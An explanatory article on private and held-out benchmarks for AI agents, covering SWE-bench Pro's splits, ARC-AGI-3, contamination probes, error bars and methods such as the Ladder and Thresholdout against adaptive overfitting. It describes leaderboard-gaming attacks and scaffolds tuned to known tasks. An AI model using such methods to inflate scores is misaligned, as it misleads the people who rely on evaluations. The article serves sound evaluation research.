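# Testing AI agents on benchmarks that are not public: what the results show and whether they can be checked

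## What is a non-public benchmark corpus, and why keep one?

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence, is a collection of tasks with a rule for scoring what a system does with them. Researchers use benchmarks to follow progress, and AI companies use high scores to attract customers. Many classic benchmarks are open, so a researcher who doubts a score can download the tasks and run the test again. For a growing number of benchmarks, the organisation that built the test keeps some or all of the tasks private, runs the systems on them and publishes the scores. Keeping tasks private stops developers from training on them, but it also means that nobody else can run the test.

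Several of these closed or half-closed benchmarks test agents. An agent is an AI model that works through several steps using tools, such as a browser, a code editor or a company's software, whereas a plain chatbot returns a single answer. To do this, the model needs a scaffold, which is the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

### One task, from start to score

SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, tests agents on software engineering. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of one task, which comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project to create a web page for every book ever published. One component looks up book details on Amazon and a service called ISBNdb, but it often finds little when a book has only a 13-digit ISBN. The agent gets the project's full code repository and a problem statement,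 and must add Google Books as a fallback source.

The statement comes with a list of requirements and an interface. The requirements cover details such as what the program must do if Google Books returns more than one result for an ISBN (log a warning and store nothing). The interface specifies the names and inputs of new functions, such as `fetch_google_book`. The agent then reads files, runs commands, edits code and submits its change.

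Two groups of tests grade the change. The first group fails on the original code and must pass after the change, which shows that the new feature works. The second group passed before and must still pass, which shows that the agent broke nothing. According to Scale Labs' web page for the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, a task counts as resolved only if both groups pass, so a mostly correct change gets no credit. The score is the percentage of tasks that the agent resolves.

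The agent does not see these tests while it works, even when the benchmark is public. In the open part of SWE-bench Pro, for example, anyone can download the tests, and a developer could train a model on them.

### The parts of a corpus

A benchmark's corpus consists of the tasks, the environments in which the agent works, the answer keys, the grading code and the pass thresholds. For the Open Library task, these are the three documents, a packaged copy of the software that starts in the same state every time, the human programmers' solution, the two groups of tests, and the rule that every test must pass. A corpus is non-public if outsiders lack some or all of it. The holder is the organisation that keeps the corpus and runs or authorises tests on it.

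The holder of a corpus can publish some parts and withhold others. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) do this in *M-GATE*, which tests how well language models know the grammar of 30 languages and is not an agent benchmark. They publish their prompts and scoring rubric but withhold the live test sentences. When they test a model on grammar, they send it the sentences without the labels "correct" or "incorrect", so a company that stored every sentence would still not have the answers. A holder can also divide a corpus by task. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how agents use external tools, has 500 private tasks and 500 public ones, which come with prompts, tool sets and worked reference solutions.

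The documents an agent receives with each task can change its score a great deal. Deng and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the public tasks twice, and it resolved 25.9% with all three documents but only 8.4% with the problem statement alone. They attribute the drop largely to tests that reject workable solutions for lacking particular names and behaviour the agent could not have guessed. Someone who knew a secret benchmark's problem statements, but not whether requirements came with them, could badly misjudge what its scores mean.

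### Who may see what in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three splits with different rules of access.

| Split | Tasks | Where the code comes from | Who can get the tasks | Where results appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Anyone | Public leaderboard |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Scale | Not on the public leaderboards |
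| Commercial | 276 | 18 private repositories of startups | Scale | A separate leaderboard |

A public split is the part of a benchmark that anyone may download. A held-out set is generally any set of tasks that the holder keeps from developers, to test a system on something it was not built or tuned on. By that definition the commercial split is also a held-out set, but Scale uses the name only for the 858 tasks. The use of "private" is even less consistent. Scale Labs calls the commercial split the "private set", while Deng and colleagues at one point use that name for the held-out one.

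The two closed splits serve different purposes. The held-out tasks resemble the public ones but come from other repositories, so Scale can later compare results on the two sets and see whether a model does suspiciously well on the public tasks. The held-out tasks are only partly secret, because their underlying code is on the open internet, but Scale does not disclose which repositories it chose or what it asks the agent to do. For both open-source splits, it picked code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a work built on the code to share that work on the same terms. According to Scale AI's announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), AI companies are very likely to leave such code out of their training data. This relies on the companies' legal caution, since no technical barrier stops a web crawler from collecting the code.

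In the commercial split, the code itself is private. Scale obtained it from early-stage startups, and Deng and colleagues explain that it cannot be released for legal reasons. They publish scores on these tasks, which are lower than on the public ones, but they analyze agents' failures in detail only on the public split, to avoid leaking anything about the startups' code.

### Degrees of withholding

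Other holders publish the tasks and hide only the answers, which is the least restrictive arrangement. SWE-bench, the older project that Scale's benchmark builds on, does this with SWE-bench Multimodal, its set of software tasks that include images. Since January 2025, SWE-bench has offered grading on a private test split, but only through its own online service. Outsiders can read the tasks and get a score, but they cannot inspect the grading.

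A stricter holder does not publish the tasks but shows them to the companies whose models it tests, since it has little choice when a model runs only on the company's own computers. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, does this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that an agent must figure out without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 "fully private" games that only a few partners may see, which are used in the foundation's prize competition. For the semi-private games, the foundation requires every model provider to agree to retain no data, but concedes that some leakage over time is still possible.

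Such agreements can fail. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that in June 2026 the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on retaining data, and the foundation would not hand over its questions on those terms. ARC Prize's *Results* does list a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3 in November.

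Under the strictest secrecy, only the holder sees the tasks. Scale comes close to this with SWE-bench Pro's held-out split, which it reserves for future analysis and internal evaluations. Such secrecy is hard to maintain during testing because, as Burkert and colleagues point out, evaluating a model necessarily sends the test items to its provider, and not every provider offers terms that rule out training on them. A holder that wants no outsider to see the tasks can test only models it can run on its own machines.

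Holders also decide how much of the results to release, separately from who sees the tasks. Item-level results show whether each system passed or failed each task, while totals give only the overall score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* records that the foundation publishes game-by-game results for the 25 public games but only aggregate scores for the other 110. A reader can learn that a model scored 97.72% without learning which games it had difficulty with, or whether another model had difficulty with the same ones.

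### Content and design

A holder can keep the corpus private and still describe the benchmark publicly. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, separate a benchmark's content from its design. Content includes the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the procedure for combining marks into one score. Design is what the makers intend the benchmark to measure, plus their evidence that the scores measure it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score captures the ability it is supposed to capture.

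Truong and colleagues' clearest example is the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps the live questions secret but publishes the test specifications and studies that compare students' scores with their later college grades. Outsiders can use those studies to judge whether the SAT predicts grades, without seeing the live questions. Truong and colleagues want AI benchmarks to work the same way, with private content and public design.

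The line between content and design is not always clear. Truong and colleagues define the scoring rule as content, but they list "scoring criteria" under design when they argue for openness. ARC-AGI-3's private games are secret, but the ARC Prize Foundation publishes the formula that scores them. On each level, the formula divides a human's number of moves by the agent's and squares the result, so an agent that needs ten times as many moves as the human earns 1%. Anyone can object that squaring is too harsh without having access to a private game. It is simplest to count scoring rules, grading code and thresholds as a part of the corpus that holders can often safely publish, and to use "design" only for the purpose and the evidence.

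### Reasons for withholding

The usual reason for keeping a benchmark non-public is to avoid contamination, the exposure of a system to test tasks or answers during training or testing. Developers train language models on a large share of the public internet, so a published task may well end up in the training data, and the model can then recall the answer instead of working it out. Truong and colleagues cite an informal check from 2023 in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. Twenty problems are a tiny sample, but the difference is hard to explain without contamination.

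Developers can also tune a system to a test without leaked answers, by studying the public tasks and building something to fit them. The ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all its public games by replaying recorded human moves. It also hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tried the scaffolds on the rest. With one scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. The model was the same throughout, and the difference came from how well the human preparation fit each game.

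A secret split makes this kind of preparation harder but not impossible. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests whether agents discriminate between groups of people when they act. Its makers say that its unpublished evaluation split guards against contamination but not against every form of gaming. This protection covers only the systems that they can rerun themselves.

Some tasks would do harm if they were published. The answer key to a test of whether an agent can break into a hospital's network, or plan the production of a pathogen, may contain a working method. The holder would have to keep that key secret even if no developer ever trained on a benchmark.

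In other cases the material belongs to somebody else, as with the startups' code in SWE-bench Pro. HELM, a Stanford benchmark project that publishes nearly everything else, withholds some items from its medical version to protect patients' confidentiality. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, has a private split of screenshots under stricter rules than most. Its makers release no results for individual samples, and they will not test a model unless its provider can adequately guarantee that it won't retain the data.

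Another reason to keep a corpus private is commercial secrecy. Good tasks are expensive to make, and some holders sell evaluation as a service. Truong and colleagues observe that those who close their benchmarks often cite contamination and gaming, but that the move also reflects companies' strategic interests. Hiding how a holder recruits its task writers, for example, protects its business from competitors but does not make scores more accurate. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive is behind the secrecy, so it helps to consider what harm would result from releasing each withheld part. Publishing a pass threshold usually does little harm to a test, whereas a leaked answer key can ruin it.

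The reason for keeping a corpus private also affects how long it must stay private. A holder who fears only contamination can publish the tasks after retiring them, and ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly every year. Patient records must stay private even after the benchmark is retired.

### Reproducing and replicating

Secrecy affects two kinds of checking differently. Reproducing a result means rerunning the same test on the same tasks and getting the same result. Replicating it means testing the same claim on new tasks built the same way. Fields define these words differently, and some authors swap them. Burkert and colleagues, for example, write that outsiders cannot rerun their items to "replicate" a score, but could build a comparable set and "reproduce" the method.

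Under the definitions above, anyone with enough computing power can try to reproduce a score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, but outsiders cannot reproduce one on the 276 commercial tasks. They could try to replicate it, but they would have to find startups willing to share their code, search its history for changes that turned failing tests into passing ones, write a problem statement and requirements for each change, and have people check the tests. Even then, a different score might only mean that the new code was easier.

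Sometimes even the holder of a private corpus can no longer reproduce its own result. *GUIGuard-Bench* removes a person's samples from all future private tests when that person withdraws consent, so an old score may refer to a set of tasks that nobody is allowed to run again.

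## What does a score on a held-back test set show?

An outsider who cannot rerun a secret test can reason only from the published score. Suppose the test's holder reports that an agent resolved 58% of its private tasks. Most people care less about those particular tasks than about whether the agent would do about as well on others of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a test as a sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible tasks. If the holder drew the tasks at random from that population, and the developer finalized the agent without seeing them, the score is a fair estimate of the agent's success rate across the population.

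*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. "58% of our tasks" describes benchmark accuracy, and it is true if the holder graded correctly. Most conclusions people draw from such a number are about generalized accuracy and require further assumptions.

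### The assumptions, and who can check them

Benchmarks most clearly fail the assumption that tasks are drawn at random. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their tasks, and 7.0% used it for all of them. Another 12.3% just used whatever data was easy to get. For the commercial split of SWE-bench Pro, Scale bought startups' code, then dropped trivial edits and any task whose tests were all irrelevant or too broad. A score on that split therefore measures performance on something like substantial, testable changes to the code of startups that were willing to sell it, and that code may or may not resemble the code that a given company wants an agent to work on.

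An outsider can read the holder's stated method but cannot confirm that the holder followed it, although simple arithmetic occasionally exposes an error. Deng and colleagues write that each repository contributes between 50 and 100 tasks, but the commercial split's 18 repositories average about 15 tasks each, so the description cannot be right for that split.

It is even harder to check that the developer finalized the system without seeing the tasks. The developer knows what was in the training data and the holder knows the tasks, but an outsider knows neither. Dates help somewhat, because a model released before the holder wrote a task cannot have trained on that task. However, the code the task is built on may be much older, so the model could have trained on that.

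The usual error formulas also assume that the tasks are independent, meaning that success on one doesn't change the chance of success on another. Tasks from the same repository break this assumption because an agent that copes with one part of a codebase will probably cope with another. The test environment can also break it in ways that a total score doesn't reveal. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. Its copy of Reddit limits how often a user may post, so an agent that gets several posting tasks in a row is much more likely to fail the later ones.

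Finally, the holder must not pick the best of several runs, because agents behave somewhat randomly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of SWE-bench tasks. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was selected. When Kapoor and colleagues tried to reproduce published agent results, many of the reported scores were higher than the best of the five runs they did themselves. They could discover this because the tasks were public. If the tasks were secret, an outsider could discover it only from the holder's log of runs.

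### What 160 out of 276 is worth

Take an invented result on a corpus the size of SWE-bench Pro's commercial split: an agent passes 160 of 276 tasks, or 58%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks is

$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n} = \sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42 / 276} \approx 0.030$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.8 points, to either side, so the agent's success rate on the population is plausibly anywhere from 52% to 64%. Anyone can calculate this from the published totals.

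Now suppose that the 276 tasks come from 18 repositories and that results within a repository correlate at 0.1. Statisticians correct for such grouping with the design effect, the factor by which the grouping multiplies the variance. For groups of equal size *m* and a correlation *ρ* within them, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + (15.3 - 1) \times 0.1 \approx 2.4$$

The 276 tasks provide as much information as about 113 independent ones (276 divided by 2.4), and the interval widens to about plus or minus 9 points, from 49% to 67%. Because this interval includes rates below 50%, it is no longer certain that the agent succeeds more often than not, as it clearly did on the naive calculation.

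A correlation of 0.1 is a modest guess. Miller measured the effect on ordinary question-and-answer tests, using models from Anthropic. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the naive one. That ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 among the versions of one problem. For RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10. Nobody outside Scale can tell where the startups' code falls in this range.

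Groups of unequal size widen the interval further. If one repository supplied 100 of the 276 tasks and the other 17 shared the rest equally, the design effect at the same correlation would be about 5.2, and the interval about plus or minus 13 points. A holder could easily remove this doubt, without revealing any tasks, by publishing the number of tasks per repository and a standard error that allows for the grouping. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results.

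Rerunning the agent reduces only part of the error. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the holder's choice of tasks and one from chance in the agent's result on each task. If the tasks range evenly from ones the agent never solves to ones it always solves, chance accounts for two thirds of the variance. Four runs per task would then halve the total, and no number of runs could remove more than two thirds. Adding tasks from the same repositories also soon stops helping. With 18 repositories and a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited supply of tasks would leave a margin of error of about 7 points, so the holder would need more repositories to reduce it further.

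### Many tests on the same tasks

So far, this section has considered one system tested once. Holders of private benchmarks usually test dozens or hundreds of systems on the same tasks, and people then look at the highest scores. A few scores will be too high by luck, and those are the most likely to rank at the top.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard bound for this situation. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one system's average on *n* independent tasks lies more than *ε* from its true rate. With *k* systems, the chance that at least one of them is that far off is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is the union bound. Together they give

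$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 276 tasks and a 5% chance of error, the margin for a single system is 8.2 points. This is wider than the earlier 5.8 because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the score or rely on a normal approximation. The margin that covers every system is 12.3 points for 100 systems and 15.3 for 10,000. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of systems, *k*. But *k* has to include every system that the holder scored, even those whose scores nobody published.

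This bound holds only if the developers fixed all *k* systems before seeing any scores. In practice, a developer tests a version, then keeps the change if the score rose and drops it if the score fell. Each new version then depends on the secret tasks through the scores of the earlier ones, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

Blum and Hardt use a deliberate attack to show how bad this can get. Suppose every hidden answer is yes or no. The attacker submits *k* lists of coin flips, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these slight advantages. The final list's score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), yet on new questions the list would do no better than chance. The error now grows with the square root of the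 number of submissions, rather than with the square root of a logarithm as before.

The same thing can happen to someone who is trying to be careful. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 attributes that are pure noise. The analyst picks attributes that correlate with the label in the training data, keeps those whose correlation has the same sign and is large enough on the held-out set, and builds a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations. The classifier's accuracy on the held-out set is above 63%, although its true accuracy is 50% because the attributes are unrelated to the label.

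The attack does not carry over directly to agent benchmarks, because an agent cannot produce a working code change by guessing at random. But a developer can still learn from scores. The ARC Prize Foundation's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, kept the same 100 private tasks from 2019 onward, and four competitions reported about 10,000 scores on them to participants, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). Even if the participants had fixed all 10,000 entries in advance, the bound above would allow an error of 25 points on 100 tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes how teams could infer features of the hidden tasks from how scores changed when they changed their programs. The foundation shows that nothing prevented this, but not that it happened. For the successor benchmark, it made two sets of 120 tasks. One set supplies the scores during a competition and the other supplies only the final scores,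 according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

### Giving less away with each score

A holder who cannot afford fresh tasks for every round can instead reveal less about the old ones. Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout for this purpose, an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the developer and the secret set. In addition to the secret set it needs a set that the developer may see, a threshold and a budget. For each system that the developer submits, it goes through these steps:

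1. It computes the system's average score on the visible set and on the secret set.
2. It compares the gap between the two with the threshold, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the score on the visible set. The developer could have computed that score alone, and learns only that the secret set roughly agrees.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the score on the secret set with a little noise added, and subtracts one from the budget.
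5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise ensures that no single secret task has much influence on any answer, a property called differential privacy. The developer can therefore react to the answers in any way at all without fitting the next system closely to the particular tasks. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *β*, every answer is within *τ* of the system's true rate, as long as fewer than *B* of the *m* submissions have overfitted the visible set. This requires a secret set of a size on the order of

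$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2} \cdot \min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B \ln(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau)}\right\}$$

The required number of secret examples again depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, so the algorithm can answer an enormous number of queries if few of them overfit. But the constants are large. For 100 submissions, answers within 10 points, a 5% chance of failure and the smallest possible budget, the full theorem requires about 1.4 million secret examples. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those values for direct use. With looser settings and 10,000 held-out examples, Thresholdout stopped the analyst in their simulation from overfitting. That is encouraging, but 10,000 is still far more than the number of tasks in any of the agent benchmarks above.

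Blum and Hardt settle for a weaker promise. Their Ladder keeps a leaderboard accurate about the best result so far, and does not try to give an accurate score for every submission. The holder chooses a step size *η*, say 2 points, and then handles each submission as follows:

1. The holder computes the submission's error rate on the secret tasks.
2. If it beats the best published error rate by more than *η*, the holder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*.
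3. Otherwise the holder repeats the old best figure, and the developer learns only that the new version was not a clear improvement.

An error rate can fall by a full step of *η* only about 1/*η* times before it reaches zero. Most replies therefore repeat the previous one, which limits the number of different histories a developer could see. Blum and Hardt count those histories and apply the union bound to every system the developer might have submitted in any of them. With a suitable step size, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). They also prove that no method can reduce this error below the order of √((log k)/n).

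With 276 tasks and 100 submissions, the Ladder's guaranteed error bound is 0.33, leaving out the constants. A bound of 33 points is too loose to be useful, but the method does better in practice. Blum and Hardt reran a photo-rating contest from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, with a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The ranking hardly changed across 1,785 submissions, and the Ladder had only a small bias under the coin-flip attack.

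Later work found weak points that matter for agents. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that participants can severely overfit the Ladder when the test set is small, as agent test sets nearly always are. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. A company that submits models under several names would have the same advantage. Many leaderboards now also publish a score for each category of task, which gives developers more feedback. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) used such feedback to attack four language-model benchmarks, and produced winners that did not come first on held-out data. The attacks could use up to 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, so many that a holder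 who runs every test itself would surely notice.

### What happened to reused test sets

The theory covers the worst case, and for a long time nobody knew how close ordinary research came to it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had tuned image classifiers for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. The classifiers' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

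Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop was caused by something other than years of reusing the test set. They split it into an adaptivity gap, which comes from tuning to the old test images; a distribution gap, which comes from differences between the old and new populations of images; and a generalization gap, which comes from chance in drawing the new sample. Chance was too small to explain the drop, since 10,000 new images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one percentage point.

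To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Each point of progress on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set, and the order of the models hardly changed. If tuning were the cause, the later models, which had gone through more rounds of it, should have gained little on the new images. The new images seem to have been slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original ImageNet levels.

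A lower score on a fresh or secret set does not by itself show that developers overfitted the old one, because two sets built by the same people with the same method can unintentionally differ in difficulty by ten points. *ARC-AGI-2* acknowledges that ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks were easier than its private ones.

Kaggle offered a cleaner experiment, because it generally divides each competition's test set at random. Participants see their scores on one part throughout the competition, and their scores on the other part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, with up to 35,000 submissions each, and found little overfitting. Even among the best entries, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

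The exceptions are more relevant to agent benchmarks than the rule. Of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, five showed large gaps between public and private scores, and all five had flawed test sets. One had a split that was not random. Three had very small public or private sets (90, 100 and 209 examples). The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from just seven people, so the effective sample was very small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting. Agent benchmarks typically have a few hundred, according to Kapoor and colleagues.

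Blum and Hardt had offered one explanation for the mild results. A researcher who uses the test set only to ask whether a new version clearly beats the old one is in effect already following the Ladder. Another explanation is that a system may absorb little from the test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that do machine-learning research, building on a proposal by Arora and Zhang. Arora and Zhang imagined describing a model to a referee who knows the field but nothing that could have leaked from the test set. If a short description is enough for this referee, the model cannot contain much information about the particular test examples.

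That reassurance is weaker for an agent with a large scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer can program knowledge of the test tasks directly into an agent, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with its program that replays recorded moves. Recht, Roelofs and their colleagues studied classifiers trained for a single job, so their findings are weak evidence about such agents.

### A clean test of the wrong thing

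A secret, well-sampled test that nobody has overfitted can still mislead if its tasks do not measure what the benchmark is meant to measure. This is the problem of construct validity. ARC-AGI-1 is an unusually clear case because its makers identified the problem themselves. The benchmark was meant to track progress towards general intelligence, and its private tasks had not leaked as far as anyone knew. The best single entry to the 2020 competition solved only 20% of these tasks, but the organisers found that the entries together had solved 49%. All these teams used some form of brute-force search through possible programs. *ARC Prize 2024* concludes that a large fraction of the tasks carried no useful signal about general intelligence.

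A benchmark that is valid for one purpose can also be misleading for another. Kapoor and colleagues examined NovelQA, which tests models on questions about whole novels and asks all the questions about a novel at once. They found that giving the model the entire book was about as accurate as retrieving only the relevant passages. Retrieval cost half as much under NovelQA's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much for users who ask one question at a time, because without retrieval they pay for the entire book again with each question. The benchmark would therefore badly mislead someone choosing a system for such users, even though every score on it was correct.

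Deng and colleagues say that SWE-bench Pro measures the ability to carry out a specified change, not to resolve ambiguity, because its tasks come with detailed requirements. Programmers spend much of their working day finding out what other people want, so a score of 58% does not show that an agent could do 58% of a programmer's job.

Bean and colleagues distinguish several kinds of evidence for construct validity, including whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability (content validity), whether they resemble real use (ecological validity) and whether scores predict later performance (predictive validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) focuses on whether scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and whether those correlations distinguish the ability from others (discriminant validity).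 An outsider who has the scores of enough systems on enough benchmarks can examine these last two without seeing the tasks. Checking the other kinds depends more on what the benchmark's holder discloses. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of validity.

### What to hold back when the system is an agent

Holding back more photographs is usually enough to test an image classifier. People expect more of an agent, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out tasks must differ from the ones its developers could see. They sorted 33 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and counted how many held back the right kind of material for their level.

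| What the benchmark is for | What it should hold back | Benchmarks that did |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions, such as grade-school mathematics problems | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task under changing conditions, such as booking a flight after the website changes | Examples from different conditions | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in a domain, such as using the web | Entire tasks | 3 of 18 |
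| Any task in any domain | Entire domains | 0 of 3 |

Kapoor and colleagues counted generously, giving credit to benchmark makers who only said they intended to add a suitable set. Seventeen of the 33 had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. The makers often had not said which level they were aiming for, so Kapoor and colleagues had to guess.

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the danger with STeP, the agent that led WebArena's leaderboard when they examined it. STeP solved 35.8% of the 812 tasks, over ten points more than the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task that WebArena contains. For example, to find a user's profile on the Reddit copy, STeP adds "/user/" and the user's name to the web address, which works until the site changes its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues do not accuse the developers of cheating, because the developers had set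 out to build procedures for tasks known in advance. But the leaderboard would mislead a company looking for an agent that can handle the web in general. Tasks on unfamiliar websites would have corrected the impression, but secret tasks on the same six websites would not, because many of the same procedures would have worked on them too.

By this standard, SWE-bench Pro holds back material of the second level. The repositories differ from split to split, but the task is always to change existing code. A good score is evidence that an agent can change unfamiliar code, but not that it can review a colleague's work or keep a server running. Adding more secret repositories would not test those other skills.

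## Does keeping the corpus private keep the scores clean?

Keeping a corpus private helps only if making it public would lead to contamination. SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from open-source Python projects, shows how much contamination can happen when tasks are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter might have been introduced around Django 4.1 or 4.2, so it evidently had some information about the project's later development.

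OpenAI then systematically tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, the description, the human programmers' fix and the tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw information about the task out of the model being tested, and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the information in its questions.

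All three models recalled some of the fixes. GPT-5.2, given a short piece of one description, produced the exact condition that the programmers had added to Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another fix had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment from that fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the complete fix from the task's identifier alone.

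This is conclusive evidence that the models had trained on some of the material, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. It says models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, but gives no figures. The probe can also miss contamination, because a model may have learned something useful from a fix that it cannot reproduce.

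When OpenAI ran its probe on SWE-bench Pro, contamination was rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The copyleft licences may be the reason, but Scale had published the tasks only five months earlier, so they had also had less time to enter training data.

An older method compares models' scores on public and private problems, without requiring the models to recite anything. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a private set of just over a thousand mathematics problems modelled on the public benchmark GSM8k. They checked that people found the two sets about equally hard. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the private problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate problems from GSM8k. Many of the leading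 models showed little sign of overfitting. Contamination therefore affected some models' scores much more than others'.

### Public and commercial scores on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro seems to offer the same kind of comparison for agents, because Scale publishes scores on both the public tasks and the startups' secret commercial tasks. *SWE-bench Pro* (2026), a page by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, shows the two leaderboards side by side. In September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the commercial ones. Every model with a score on both leaderboards did worse on the commercial tasks.

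The two splits use different repositories, and nobody has shown that they are equally hard, so the ten-point gap may not come from contamination. Scale did not report how often human programmers solve the tasks in either split, so the comparison lacks the check that made GSM1k informative. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower commercial scores to the difficulty of navigating companies' codebases. They also found that on some repositories in the public split every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while on others certain models solved more than half.

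Scores also depend on how much work an agent may do. Scale Labs ran some models with a limit of 50 turns and a cap on cost, and others with up to 250 turns and no cap. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 17.6% of the public tasks under the tighter limits and 42.7% under the looser ones. Its only commercial score, 9.1%, dates from the benchmark's launch, when Scale was comparing commercial scores with capped public ones. The gap between the 9.1% and the capped public score is 8.5 points. Morph compares the 9.1% with the uncapped 42.7% instead, which makes the gap look like 34 points.

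The table below pairs scores that are as comparable as the published figures allow. For the 2025 models, the public scores come from capped runs. For the 2026 models, Scale used the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent, on both splits.

| Model | Year of test | Public split | Commercial split | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 | 1.9 |
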